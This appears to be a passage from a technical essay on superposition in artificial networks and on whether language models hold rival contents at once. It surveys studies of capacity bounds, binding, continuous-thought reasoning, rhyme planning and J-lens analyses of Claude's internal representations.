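The limit could instead come from inhibition between workspace neurons, or from a slow central process that can handle only one input at a time. The brain might then resolve most conflicts between rivals elsewhere, as it may do in binocular rivalry. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the tone and the letter the same and changing only what they mean, so that they describe two different objects in one condition and give contradictory information about the same object in the other. If the delay were equally long in both conditions, avoiding contradiction would be a poor explanation for the delay.

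## Many contents in one vector in artificial networks

The monkeys that Xie and colleagues recorded remembered several places as a sum of patterns, each with its own directions in the space of neural activity. A space with d dimensions has only d directions that are all at right angles to each other. Artificial networks can fit in more by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Contents are in superposition when they are added together in one vector and each can still be recovered. Researchers who study artificial networks usually use the word only when there are more possible contents than dimensions, so that some directions must overlap.

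Premise 2 holds that consumers cannot reliably separate the contents of a mixed message. Researchers can test this directly in artificial networks because they can inspect every number in them and use a short calculation to predict when separation should fail.

### Why there is room for so many directions

If we rotate the axes so that one content vector cⱼ of length 1 points along the first axis, its dot product with any other content vector cᵢ is the first entry of cᵢ. Since cᵢ also has length 1, the squares of its d entries add up to 1. If cᵢ points in a random direction, no entry tends to be larger than the others, so each square averages 1/d. The dot product is therefore as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is 1/√d. The vectors in the open language model Llama 3.1 8B have d = 4,096 entries, which gives a typical size of 1/64, or about 0.016. The angle between two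 such vectors is typically within a degree or so of a right angle.

Much larger overlaps are very rare. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives an upper bound of 2exp(−dε²/2) on the chance that two random vectors overlap by more than ε. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.6 in a billion. A set of N vectors contains about N²/2 pairs, so we expect fewer than one pair to overlap by more than ε as long as N stays below exp(dε²/4), or about 28,000. Allowing overlaps of up to 0.15 raises this limit to about 10 billion. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the limit.

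### How noisy the reading is

Suppose k contents are present at strength 1, and a consumer looks for another content that is absent. The reading should be 0, but it is the sum of k random overlaps. Each has a mean square of 1/d, and because they are independent, the mean squares add up to k/d. The typical error is therefore

noise ≈ √(k/d)

With d = 4,096, this gives about 0.08 for 25 contents and about 0.49 for 1,000. If the content is present, the reading is 1 plus the noise from the other k − 1 contents.

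In the earlier example where every pair of vectors had the same positive overlap, the error grew in proportion to the number of contents. Random overlaps have different signs and partly cancel, so a hundred times as many contents produce only ten times the error.

A threshold removes most of this noise. If the consumer treats any reading above 0.5 as "present" and anything lower as "absent", it makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds 0.5. The table shows how many mistakes to expect with a million possible contents and noise that follows a bell curve.

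| Contents present | Typical noise | Absent contents read as present | Present contents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | fewer than 0.001 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 | fewer than 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 156,000 | about 156 |

This works only if the contents are sparse, meaning that few of the possible ones are present at once. Absent contents add nothing to the sum, so even a million of them do no harm until the noise pushes some over the threshold.

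Vompa proves a more cautious version. To keep all m readings within ε of the truth, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

A vector with 4,096 dimensions is enough for 26 contents at once, given a million possible contents, an error of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure. The limit calculated from the bell curve behind the table is about 31. Both numbers are well above one and close to the roughly 25 active concepts that Gurnee and colleagues estimated in Claude, although Claude's vectors may have a different number of dimensions.

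The threshold shows whether a content is present but not how strong it is. This is a problem for consumers that use strengths as probabilities. In the earlier example, the walker should stop if the chance of a snake is above 1 per cent, but noise of 0.08 would hide a strength of 0.01. A broadcast of many contents could still carry such a small probability if the network amplified it first or gave "possible snake" its own vector at full strength.

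### When the directions are not random

Random directions are a generous assumption. Someone choosing from the million contents to fool one consumer would need only about eight, all with unusually large positive overlaps, to push its reading past 0.5. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that if a simple weighted-sum readout has to work for every possible set of k contents, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k². For a typical set, growth in proportion to k is enough, according to Vompa's formula.

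Real contents probably fall in between, because related ones tend to occur together and may point in similar directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". The overlap helps when both are present, but it could mislead a consumer of the vector when the topic is Christmas in July. Rival interpretations of one object may also be more alike than random contents are, so √(k/d) could underestimate the crosstalk between them.

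A consumer can compensate for overlap between contents by reading with a vector that differs from the content's own. Garg and his co-authors illustrate this with the contents "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap by 0.6. The reading vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Both contents can then be present at any strength without crosstalk. Every content can have such a reading vector only if there are no more contents than dimensions, but a consumer could still separate the few contents that matter most to it this way.

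Consumers can also read the broadcast more than once. One method finds the strongest content, subtracts its vector from the broadcast, and then reads what is left. Vompa replaced the internal vectors of an open language model, Qwen3-4B, with reconstructions that used at most 32 contents each. The model's prediction error rose by 0.100 when the contents came from a single reading, and by 0.041 when they came from repeated subtraction. Another repeated method gave little or no improvement.

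### How networks learn to share dimensions

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, a similar idea from the 1990s, pack several items into one vector of fixed length. A query to this vector returns a noisy version of one item, which a "clean-up memory" replaces with the closest vector on a list of known items. Plate designed this scheme by hand, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn superposition by themselves.

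In one experiment, a network had to compress five features, meaning the contents it can represent, into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

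This depended on a ReLU, a nonlinear step at the output that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, networks of this kind never stored more features than they had dimensions. A ReLU makes negative crosstalk harmless when only one feature is present. The network can also subtract a small amount from every reading to remove slight positive crosstalk, though this weakens the genuine signals too.

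*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first is present, and a negative h means the second is. If each feature is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, a ReLU readout recovers about 99 per cent of the variation in each. The best linear readout recovers only half, however rare the features are. But if both features are present, h is zero, and the readout gives zero for both, as if neither were present.

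A network might store rivals in this way. Since nothing is both a rope and a snake, a network trained on settled descriptions could save a dimension by giving them opposite directions. An equal mixture would then cancel completely, and no consumer could recover either candidate from the broadcast. The earlier blend also left the movement process with a reading of zero, but another consumer could still have found both candidates in it. Here, the network's way of saving space would prevent the rivals from coexisting.

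*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial superposition, in which a network still leaves out some features, from full superposition, in which it represents all of them. Shi and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who predicted that errors from crosstalk between many overlapping features should shrink in proportion to one over the network's width. In open language models, the error shrank in proportion to one over width to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. This supports the idea that large models use superposition heavily, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

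### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Superposition became popular as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things. In a well-known case, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In late 2026, researchers disagreed about how common such neurons are.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per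 cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures are jobs that grew during training, as when a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Other researchers have reported similar results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using features extracted with a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

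In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author.

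inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, offers a partial challenge. This study measured how many neurons a model has to keep active for each token, meaning a word or part of a word, if its prediction error is to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each of those neurons may have a clear job, yet a single prediction depends on a huge number of them.

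Contents can share a vector whichever side of the dispute is right, because the dispute is about what single neurons do. In the two-neuron example at the start, both neurons respond to both snake and rope, yet a consumer can recover each content exactly. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same general distinction.

In a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, the shared vector is the residual stream. There is one at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons that write to residual streams of 4,096 dimensions. Even if each neuron represented exactly one concept, their vectors could not all be at right angles to each other, because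 there are more neurons than dimensions. If neurons mix concepts, each concept is a pattern across several neurons, and these patterns also add up in the residual stream.

### Computing with contents that share a vector

Consumers often have to combine contents as well as detect them. A walker might need to jump back only if the shape is a snake and it is close. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) describes how one layer of neurons could compute the "and" of every pair of contents, using far fewer neurons than pairs.

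Each neuron receives a random selection of the contents, which are either present (1) or absent (0). It adds them up, subtracts 1, and passes on the result if it is positive, so it is active only if at least two of its contents are present. To check for "snake" and "close", a consumer averages the outputs of the many neurons that receive both. Each of these neurons also serves many other pairs, which will activate some of them by chance, but this has little effect on the average if few contents are present.

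If the input contents are in superposition and only a fixed number are present at once, the number of neurons needed for all of the roughly N²/2 pairs grows roughly as √N, apart from logarithmic factors. Those factors can be enormous. Shi and colleagues point out that in a version with separate inputs, the number of neurons grows with the eighth power of log N, which is about 25 billion for a million contents. The result therefore shows that this kind of computation is possible in principle, but gives little idea of what a network of realistic size can do.

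Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found an upper limit by counting information. Suppose a network design must be able to compute any list of M pairs, in any order, given the right weights. Specifying the list takes about M log M bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and d neurons in each has about d² weights, and each weight stores a limited number of bits, so M can be at most about d²/log d. Ignoring constants, that is 1.4 million for d = 4,096, whereas the number of contents a vector can store grows exponentially with d. The limit applies only to a design that must handle any list, so a network built for one fixed task, such as Hänni and colleagues' network for all pairs, can be smaller.

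It has been harder to show that training produces such networks. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. In 2025, Braun and colleagues found that the network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, and concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to a quirk of the design that mixed the inputs in the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

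Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then changed the error measure used in training. With squared error and no mixing, the network handled half the inputs and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more, it handled all 100, although its outputs were about a fifth too weak. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Whether a network shares neurons among inputs can therefore depend on how training penalises mistakes.

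A network may not use every combination that researchers can read from it. Hänni and colleagues found that a suitable readout can recover every pair even from some layers with random weights. To show that a consumer relies on a combination, researchers have to change the combination and see whether the consumer's behaviour changes.

### Networks that process several inputs at once

Some engineers have deliberately trained networks to work on mixtures of inputs. In 2022, Murahari and colleagues introduced DataMUX, which lets a network process many unrelated inputs in one pass. Each input first goes through its own fixed transformation, which works like a tag. The system then combines the transformed inputs into one representation, the same size as a single input's, and the main network processes this mixture. A final layer learns to separate the answers.

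In one test, the network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When it processed 20 inputs at once, its accuracy was less than 2 percentage points below that of an ordinary transformer, and it handled about 11 times as many inputs per second. With 40 inputs, its accuracy was less than 4 points lower, and it handled about 18 times as many per second.

In 2023, Menet and colleagues built MIMONets, which combine each input with a random key and then add the results together. Image networks that processed several pictures at once ran two to four times as fast as ordinary networks, and their accuracy ranged from 3.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Transformers that processed two to four long sequences at once lost 1.1 to 3.4 points of accuracy on average.

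Accuracy in these experiments falls gradually as inputs are added. This contradicts the idea that two messages on a shared channel must spoil each other, as they do in the communications model that Musslick and colleagues describe. The results also fit the earlier suggestion that consumers can learn to read mixtures if they train on mixtures. But these systems apply the same kind of processing to every input and give each a separate answer, and the answers don't have to agree. The experiments therefore bear on premise 2 but not on premises 3 or 4.

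### Which property belongs to which object

Suppose a broadcast contains "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", all at full strength. A consumer could read all four perfectly and still be unable to distinguish a scene with a red square and a blue circle from one with a blue square and a red circle, because both scenes produce the same sum. Keeping track of which property belongs to which object is called binding.

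One solution is to give every combination of features, such as "red square", its own vector. The vector space has room for them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 10 colours, 10 shapes, 10 sizes and 10 positions, there are 10,000 combinations, and a consumer interested only in red would have to recognise 1,000 of them.

Tags avoid this problem. Plate's method uses circular convolution to combine two vectors into a third of the same length. Given the third vector and either original, an approximate inverse recovers the other. A simpler version uses a random list of +1s and −1s as each object's tag. "Red" and "square" are multiplied, entry by entry, by the first object's tag, "blue" and "circle" are multiplied by the second's, and the results are added. Multiplying the sum by the first tag again restores "red" and "square", because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. It also scrambles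 "blue" and "circle" into noise. A consumer that looks for "red" gets 1 plus noise from the three other contents of about √(3/4,096), or 0.03. The tags use no extra dimensions, and the same noise formula applies.

Language models appear to learn tags of their own. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave models sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", then asked where each person lived. They found that the models added one vector to the representations of both "Alice" and "France" and a different one to those of "Bob" and "Thailand". When the researchers swapped these tags, the models answered that Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

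However, "Alice" and "Bob" are at different token positions, so each has its own residual stream. The tags mark which vectors belong together, but they don't have to keep both pairs separate within one vector. A transformer can therefore handle many objects without having to solve the hardest form of the binding problem, unlike a workspace that broadcasts a single vector.

The tags also become less reliable as lists grow longer. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that models often retrieve a paired item by its place in the list, but that this method becomes noisy in the middle of long lists. The models compensate with two other methods, one that uses the paired word itself and one that points directly to the answer.

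Images are harder because objects don't arrive as separate words. In 2024, Campbell and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on crowded scenes. The models could find an object with a unique colour however many others there were, but when the target differed only in its combination of colour and shape, accuracy fell as more objects were added. The models also made more errors describing scenes whose objects shared features in ways that made them easy to mix up. People make similar mistakes when they see several coloured shapes very briefly, such as reporting a red square when the square was blue.

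Campbell and colleagues suggest that looking at one object at a time prevents this confusion. This reason for processing contents in turn applies even when the contents are compatible, as a red square and a blue circle are. It would explain why a broadcast can hold only so many objects better than why it must choose between rope and snake. Tags might even make it easier to broadcast rival interpretations together, by attaching "coiled" and "alive" to the snake and "frayed" to the rope.

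The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues reported in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) that vision-language models had learned to tag objects by their position in the picture, and that binding errors occurred when this tagging failed. Some newer models can also inspect a scene piece by piece. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, can crop and enlarge parts of an image while it reasons, which lets it process fewer objects at a time.

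## Holding rival answers at once in language-model reasoning

A vector that can hold many compatible contents could still hold rival ones poorly. Language models offer a way to test this, because they often have several plausible next steps but can write only one.

When a language model writes out its reasoning as a chain of thought, at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Its next input is that token's embedding, the vector that represents the token. If "rope" has a probability of 0.6 and "snake" 0.4, and the model picks "rope", the new input contains nothing about snakes. The model can still use vectors from earlier positions, so the alternative isn't completely lost, but the written reasoning continues from "rope".

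### Feeding back a vector in place of a word

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut that skips this choice. Normally, the model turns the vector from its final layer into word probabilities. With Coconut, it uses that vector directly as the next input. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", it goes back to writing words.

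Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in stages. The first stage used written chains of thought, and each later stage replaced another written step with a continuous thought. Training scored only the remaining words, so nothing specified what a continuous thought should contain.

The main test of Coconut, ProsQA, consists of made-up facts such as "every dax is a wug" and a question about which of two categories something belongs to. The facts form a graph with many dead ends. Coconut got 97.0 per cent of the answers right, compared with 77.5 per cent for written reasoning. On school mathematics problems it scored 34.1 per cent, worse than written reasoning (42.9) but better than answering immediately (16.5).

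To find out what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words partway through. In one example, after one thought, the model gave the most probable of four next categories a probability of only 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to a category that followed from a different one of the four. The researchers compared this to breadth-first search, which advances along every route at once.

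Their control experiments make that interpretation doubtful. A model trained in the same stages, but with the written steps deleted, scored 95.5 per cent on ProsQA, and one with fixed filler tokens in place of the thoughts scored 96.6 per cent. Most of the improvement on this task therefore seems to come from the training schedule. The thoughts made more difference in mathematics, where the same controls scored only 21.6 and 24.1 per cent.

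### A whole search frontier in one vector

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-layer transformer can search a graph in parallel. Suppose a walker is at junction A, and the one-way paths are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G. The question is whether the walker can reach E or G.

Give each junction a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. In the construction, the starting vector and the first two thoughts are

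t₀ = u_A

t₁ = (u_A + u_B + u_C)/√3

t₂ = (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E)/√5

Each thought is the sum of all the junctions the walker can reach within that many steps, scaled back to length 1.

The model uses two layers to get from one thought to the next. The first layer copies the start and end of each path onto a marker in the prompt. The second layer compares the current thought with the start of each path. For t₁, the dot product is 1/√3, or about 0.58, for the paths that start at A, B or C, and zero for the path that starts at F. The layer then adds the ends of the matching paths to the thought. It also adds a little of G, because attention always gives some weight to everything. A final step removes any content below a threshold and makes the rest equally strong.

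The model compares t₂ with both destinations. The dot product is about 0.45 for E and zero for G, so it answers E. A model reasoning in words might have chosen B first, reached the dead end at D and had to go back.

The theorem assumes that the token vectors are at right angles to each other, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. It also assumes that the input has a maximum length, that exactly one of the two destinations is reachable, and that the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two connected points. The best method Zhu and colleagues know of for a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in words takes on the order of n² steps for n points, but they leave open whether fewer steps would be enough.

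B and C are rival next steps because the walker can't take both paths, but "B is reachable" and "C is reachable" are both true. The vector can hold both because it represents where the walker could go, and the model doesn't have to act on any of these possibilities until it answers. This is another counterexample to the strongest form of the argument for a single winner, though only for a system whose contents and consumers fit together this well.

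Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA problems of three or four steps. It was almost always right, while a 12-layer network that reasoned in words was right 83 per cent of the time. Between the first thought and the fourth, the two-layer network's average attention score for paths on the correct route fell from 2.54 to 2.23, while its score for all paths leading out from the edge of the search fell from 2.12 to 0.61. The score for unreachable paths rose from 0.04 to 0.12. The trained network began by treating the candidates almost equally and increasingly favoured one, whereas the construction keeps them equal throughout.

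### Do trained models search in parallel?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models with continuous thoughts depend on them. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) took four models already trained on ordinary language and trained them further with the Coconut method. Removing the thoughts lowered the models' accuracy on ProsQA by at most 1.0 percentage point. When the researchers read off which categories the thoughts favoured, the final answer dominated from the beginning. The models had apparently learned to find the answer while reading the question and then copy it from thought to thought.

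In networks trained from scratch, by contrast, the thoughts favoured the correct next step but kept substantial probability on its rivals. Without the thoughts, a two-layer network's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent, so removing the thoughts seems to have disrupted the network's ability to answer at all. The drop therefore probably overstates how much information the thoughts held.

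These networks also had plenty of room, with 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of only 40 tokens. Width mattered. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues held the parameter count at about 15 million, a network with two layers and 768 dimensions scored 96.0 per cent, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4 per cent and did almost as well without its thoughts. No network with 64 dimensions or fewer exceeded 68.3 per cent. Zhu and colleagues' construction, as written, would need more than 120 dimensions for 40 tokens, although trained networks don't have to follow it.

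Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the search for parallel exploration in GPT-2. They found the pattern that Hao and colleagues had reported, but it also appeared in a model with filler tokens and no feedback loop. A Coconut model with a disrupted training schedule showed the opposite pattern, even though it had the loop. Removing the thoughts from the standard Coconut model lowered its accuracy on the graph problems only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent.

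On arithmetic, removing the continuous thoughts cut the model's accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent. Yet Aswal and colleagues rarely found two intermediate results in the same thought. This is little evidence about whether a thought can hold rival answers, because the intermediate results of one calculation are compatible. But it shows that a model can depend heavily on continuous thoughts without using them to explore alternatives.

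The evidence suggests that small networks can learn to hold rival routes when training encourages it, but pretrained models tend to find a shortcut. Prior training on written reasoning can't fully explain this difference, because some of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' small networks first learned to reason in words and still kept rival routes in their thoughts afterwards.

### Mixing the embeddings of rival words

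Coconut requires extra training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed a method that works with an ordinary model. At each reasoning step, the model receives an average of the word embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

ẽ = Σ pₖeₖ

If the candidates are "rope" and "snake", the next input is a blend of the two. In practice, the method keeps only the 5 to 30 most probable tokens. The model chooses single words again when it writes its answer.

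The justification is that the correct probability of an answer y, given a question x, is an average over the possible next words t:

p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

Soft Thinking approximates this with one calculation on the averaged word. The approximation would be exact if the network's response to a mixture of words always equaled the average of its responses to each word. The two generally differ because language models contain many nonlinear steps.

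Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 32 or 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy on mathematics and science questions rose by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the models used 12 to 22 per cent fewer tokens. Accuracy on programming problems rose by less than a point.

The mixtures may not have caused these gains. Soft Thinking also includes a rule that ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for many steps in a row. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model QwQ-32B scored 76.9 per cent with ordinary reasoning, 83.3 per cent with Soft Thinking and 73.3 per cent with Soft Thinking but no stopping rule. The three methods ranked in the same order on a programming test. The researchers also reported results for the best-performing settings of the rule.

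Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that Soft Thinking usually made models perform worse. The table gives average percentage scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Most probable word | Randomly sampled word | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
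| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Wu and colleagues describe ending the reasoning only when the end marker becomes the most probable token. This lack of an early stopping rule may partly explain the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues.

Researchers examined nearly a million reasoning steps in QwQ-32B to find out what models do with a mixture of candidate words. At each step, they compared the model's next predictions when given the mixture, only the strongest word, and only the second strongest. The mixture usually produced nearly the same prediction as the strongest word, while the second strongest produced a very different one.

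Much of this could reflect how lopsided the mixtures were. In the same model, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the mixtures' average entropy (how evenly the weights are spread) and found it slightly lower than that of a 95-to-5 split between two words. A model that receives a mixture made almost entirely of "rope" should behave as if it had received "rope" alone.

Wu and colleagues ran a more demanding test on steps where the two leading words led to different continuations. They weighted the words 0.6 and 0.4, then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word readout to its earlier layers. For the first two or three layers, words associated with both continuations became more prominent. After that, the stronger word's continuation took over and the other faded. This is good evidence that an ordinary model turns a fairly even mixture into something close to a single winner,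 although a weak trace of the other continuation could remain below the top ten words the researchers examined.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a related effect when they gave Pythia-1B, an open language model, equal mixtures of random words. The model's prediction concentrated on a few tokens in the last layers, however many words they mixed. This effect developed gradually during training and did not appear with random weights. But a confident next-word prediction does not show which of the mixed words produced it, so this result is weaker evidence than the 0.6-to-0.4 test that one of them prevailed over the others.

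Adding noise to the mixture made Soft Thinking slightly better than ordinary sampling. The best version adds a random number to the logarithm of each word's probability before computing the new weights. These numbers are distributed so that each word gets the largest weight with exactly its original probability. The method thus picks a top word at random and keeps some of the other words mixed in. It beat sampling a single word by only 0.4 to 1.1 points, so most of the recovery seems to come from varying which word gets the largest weight.

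### Several tasks from one prompt

Ordinary models do better when they compute the rival answers themselves. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Xiong, Cai and colleagues gave models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. One prompt contained 20 examples each of sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, in random order. When asked for 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11.

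The answers can differ in more than language. In another test, the tasks were to copy the first of two numbers, copy the second, or add them. In every set of tasks, the three large models that Xiong and colleagues tested gave noticeable probability to the correct answers to at least two. They divided it unevenly and gave almost none to some tasks, such as giving the last letter of a word.

Language models can hold rival answers at once even if they are trained on only one task at a time. Xiong and colleagues trained a small network on prompts where the task was always to retrieve the character at one fixed position in a string. When they then gave it prompts in which half the examples retrieved the second character and half the sixth, it gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. So the earlier idea that consumers trained on single contents would read mixtures poorly does not always hold.

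When a model infers a task from examples, one of its internal vectors indicates which task to perform. When the examples came from different tasks, this vector lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, and its position depended on the proportion of examples from each. The researchers also averaged two task vectors and inserted the result into Llama-3 8B, which then gave probability to both tasks' answers. This worked less well than mixing the examples, because it also made irrelevant answers more probable.

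Training may explain why this blend survives when a mixture of word embeddings collapses. During training, a model receives one token at each position, but it often has to predict text when several continuations are plausible. It is therefore trained to spread probability over several outputs, but not to process two words at once as input. As with the labels "rope" and "snake", an average of possible answers is useful when each answer has its own output.

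The mixture rarely lasts beyond the first word, because once the model has produced a token, it tends to continue with one task. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". For example, if the model's answer to the sum begins with "cent", the French for "hundred", only the French version is a sensible continuation. They point to a 2024 method by Shen and colleagues that generates several texts at once by feeding a superposition of embeddings back into the model. A different way of choosing words may therefore delay the collapse.

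### Candidate rhymes

A model can also hold candidates for a word it won't write until later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the features for a planned rhyme and adding those for another changed how the line ended, but only when done at the line break.

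"Rabbit" and "habit" are rival candidates for the last word of the line, though the model doesn't have to select one at the line break. This is stronger evidence of holding rival answers at once than a spread of next-word probabilities, because the candidates are for a word several positions away. But it is a single example, and the two answers partly overlap because both words have the sound the rhyme needs.

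Later studies of other models mostly test whether a model plans a rhyme, not whether it holds several at once. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in models with as few as one billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the vectors at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in larger ones. But altering those vectors showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them.

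*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing the rhyme features of Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed the rhyme they produced. When the researchers removed the change but kept the words the altered model had written before the rhyme, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. So the earlier words had done little to prepare for the new rhyme, and a model has little need to settle on one rhyme early when the line fits either.

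## The 2026 experiments on Claude's internal workspace

Claude 3.5 Haiku can have "rabbit" and "habit" active at once as candidates for one rhyme, but that example doesn't show how many processes inside the model can use either word. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published a much larger study in which they searched several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, for representations that behave like the contents of a global workspace. The model should be able to report such contents, keep them in mind on request and use them in many different tasks. They found a group of these representations, which they called the J-space, and tested how many contents it carries at once and what happens when two compete.

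### Finding the words a model is ready to say

At its last layer, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies U to earlier layers too, but it becomes less reliable the earlier the layer, because a concept's direction can change from layer to layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this change in three steps.

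1. Make a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and position, and calculate how the final layer's vector changes at that position and every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that records these effects.
2. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 passages of text, which gives one matrix J for each layer.
3. Multiply the residual stream h at that layer by J, and then by U.

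Apart from a rescaling step, the scores are U·J·h, so each token's score is the dot product of h with a fixed direction, the token's J-lens vector. This is the same operation as the readout w · cⱼ.

The averaging removes effects specific to one passage and leaves directions that tend to make the model output a word, now or later, in many contexts. The model is ready to use a high-scoring word, even if it never writes it.

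The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could add up to almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the vectors that combine a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative strengths. Each vector in the J-space has the same form as the broadcast w = Σ aᵢcᵢ, with all but a few strengths at zero.

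Layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. Before about layer 38, the lens shows mostly noise, and after about layer 92, it shows the next word the model will write. In between, it often shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes its answer from 8 to 6.

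These directions affect the model's answers more than their size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space part of the model's representation of a concept accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Changing the J-space part put a substitute among the model's five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials, while an equally large change to the rest of the representation did so in 5 per cent.

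### One swap, several answers

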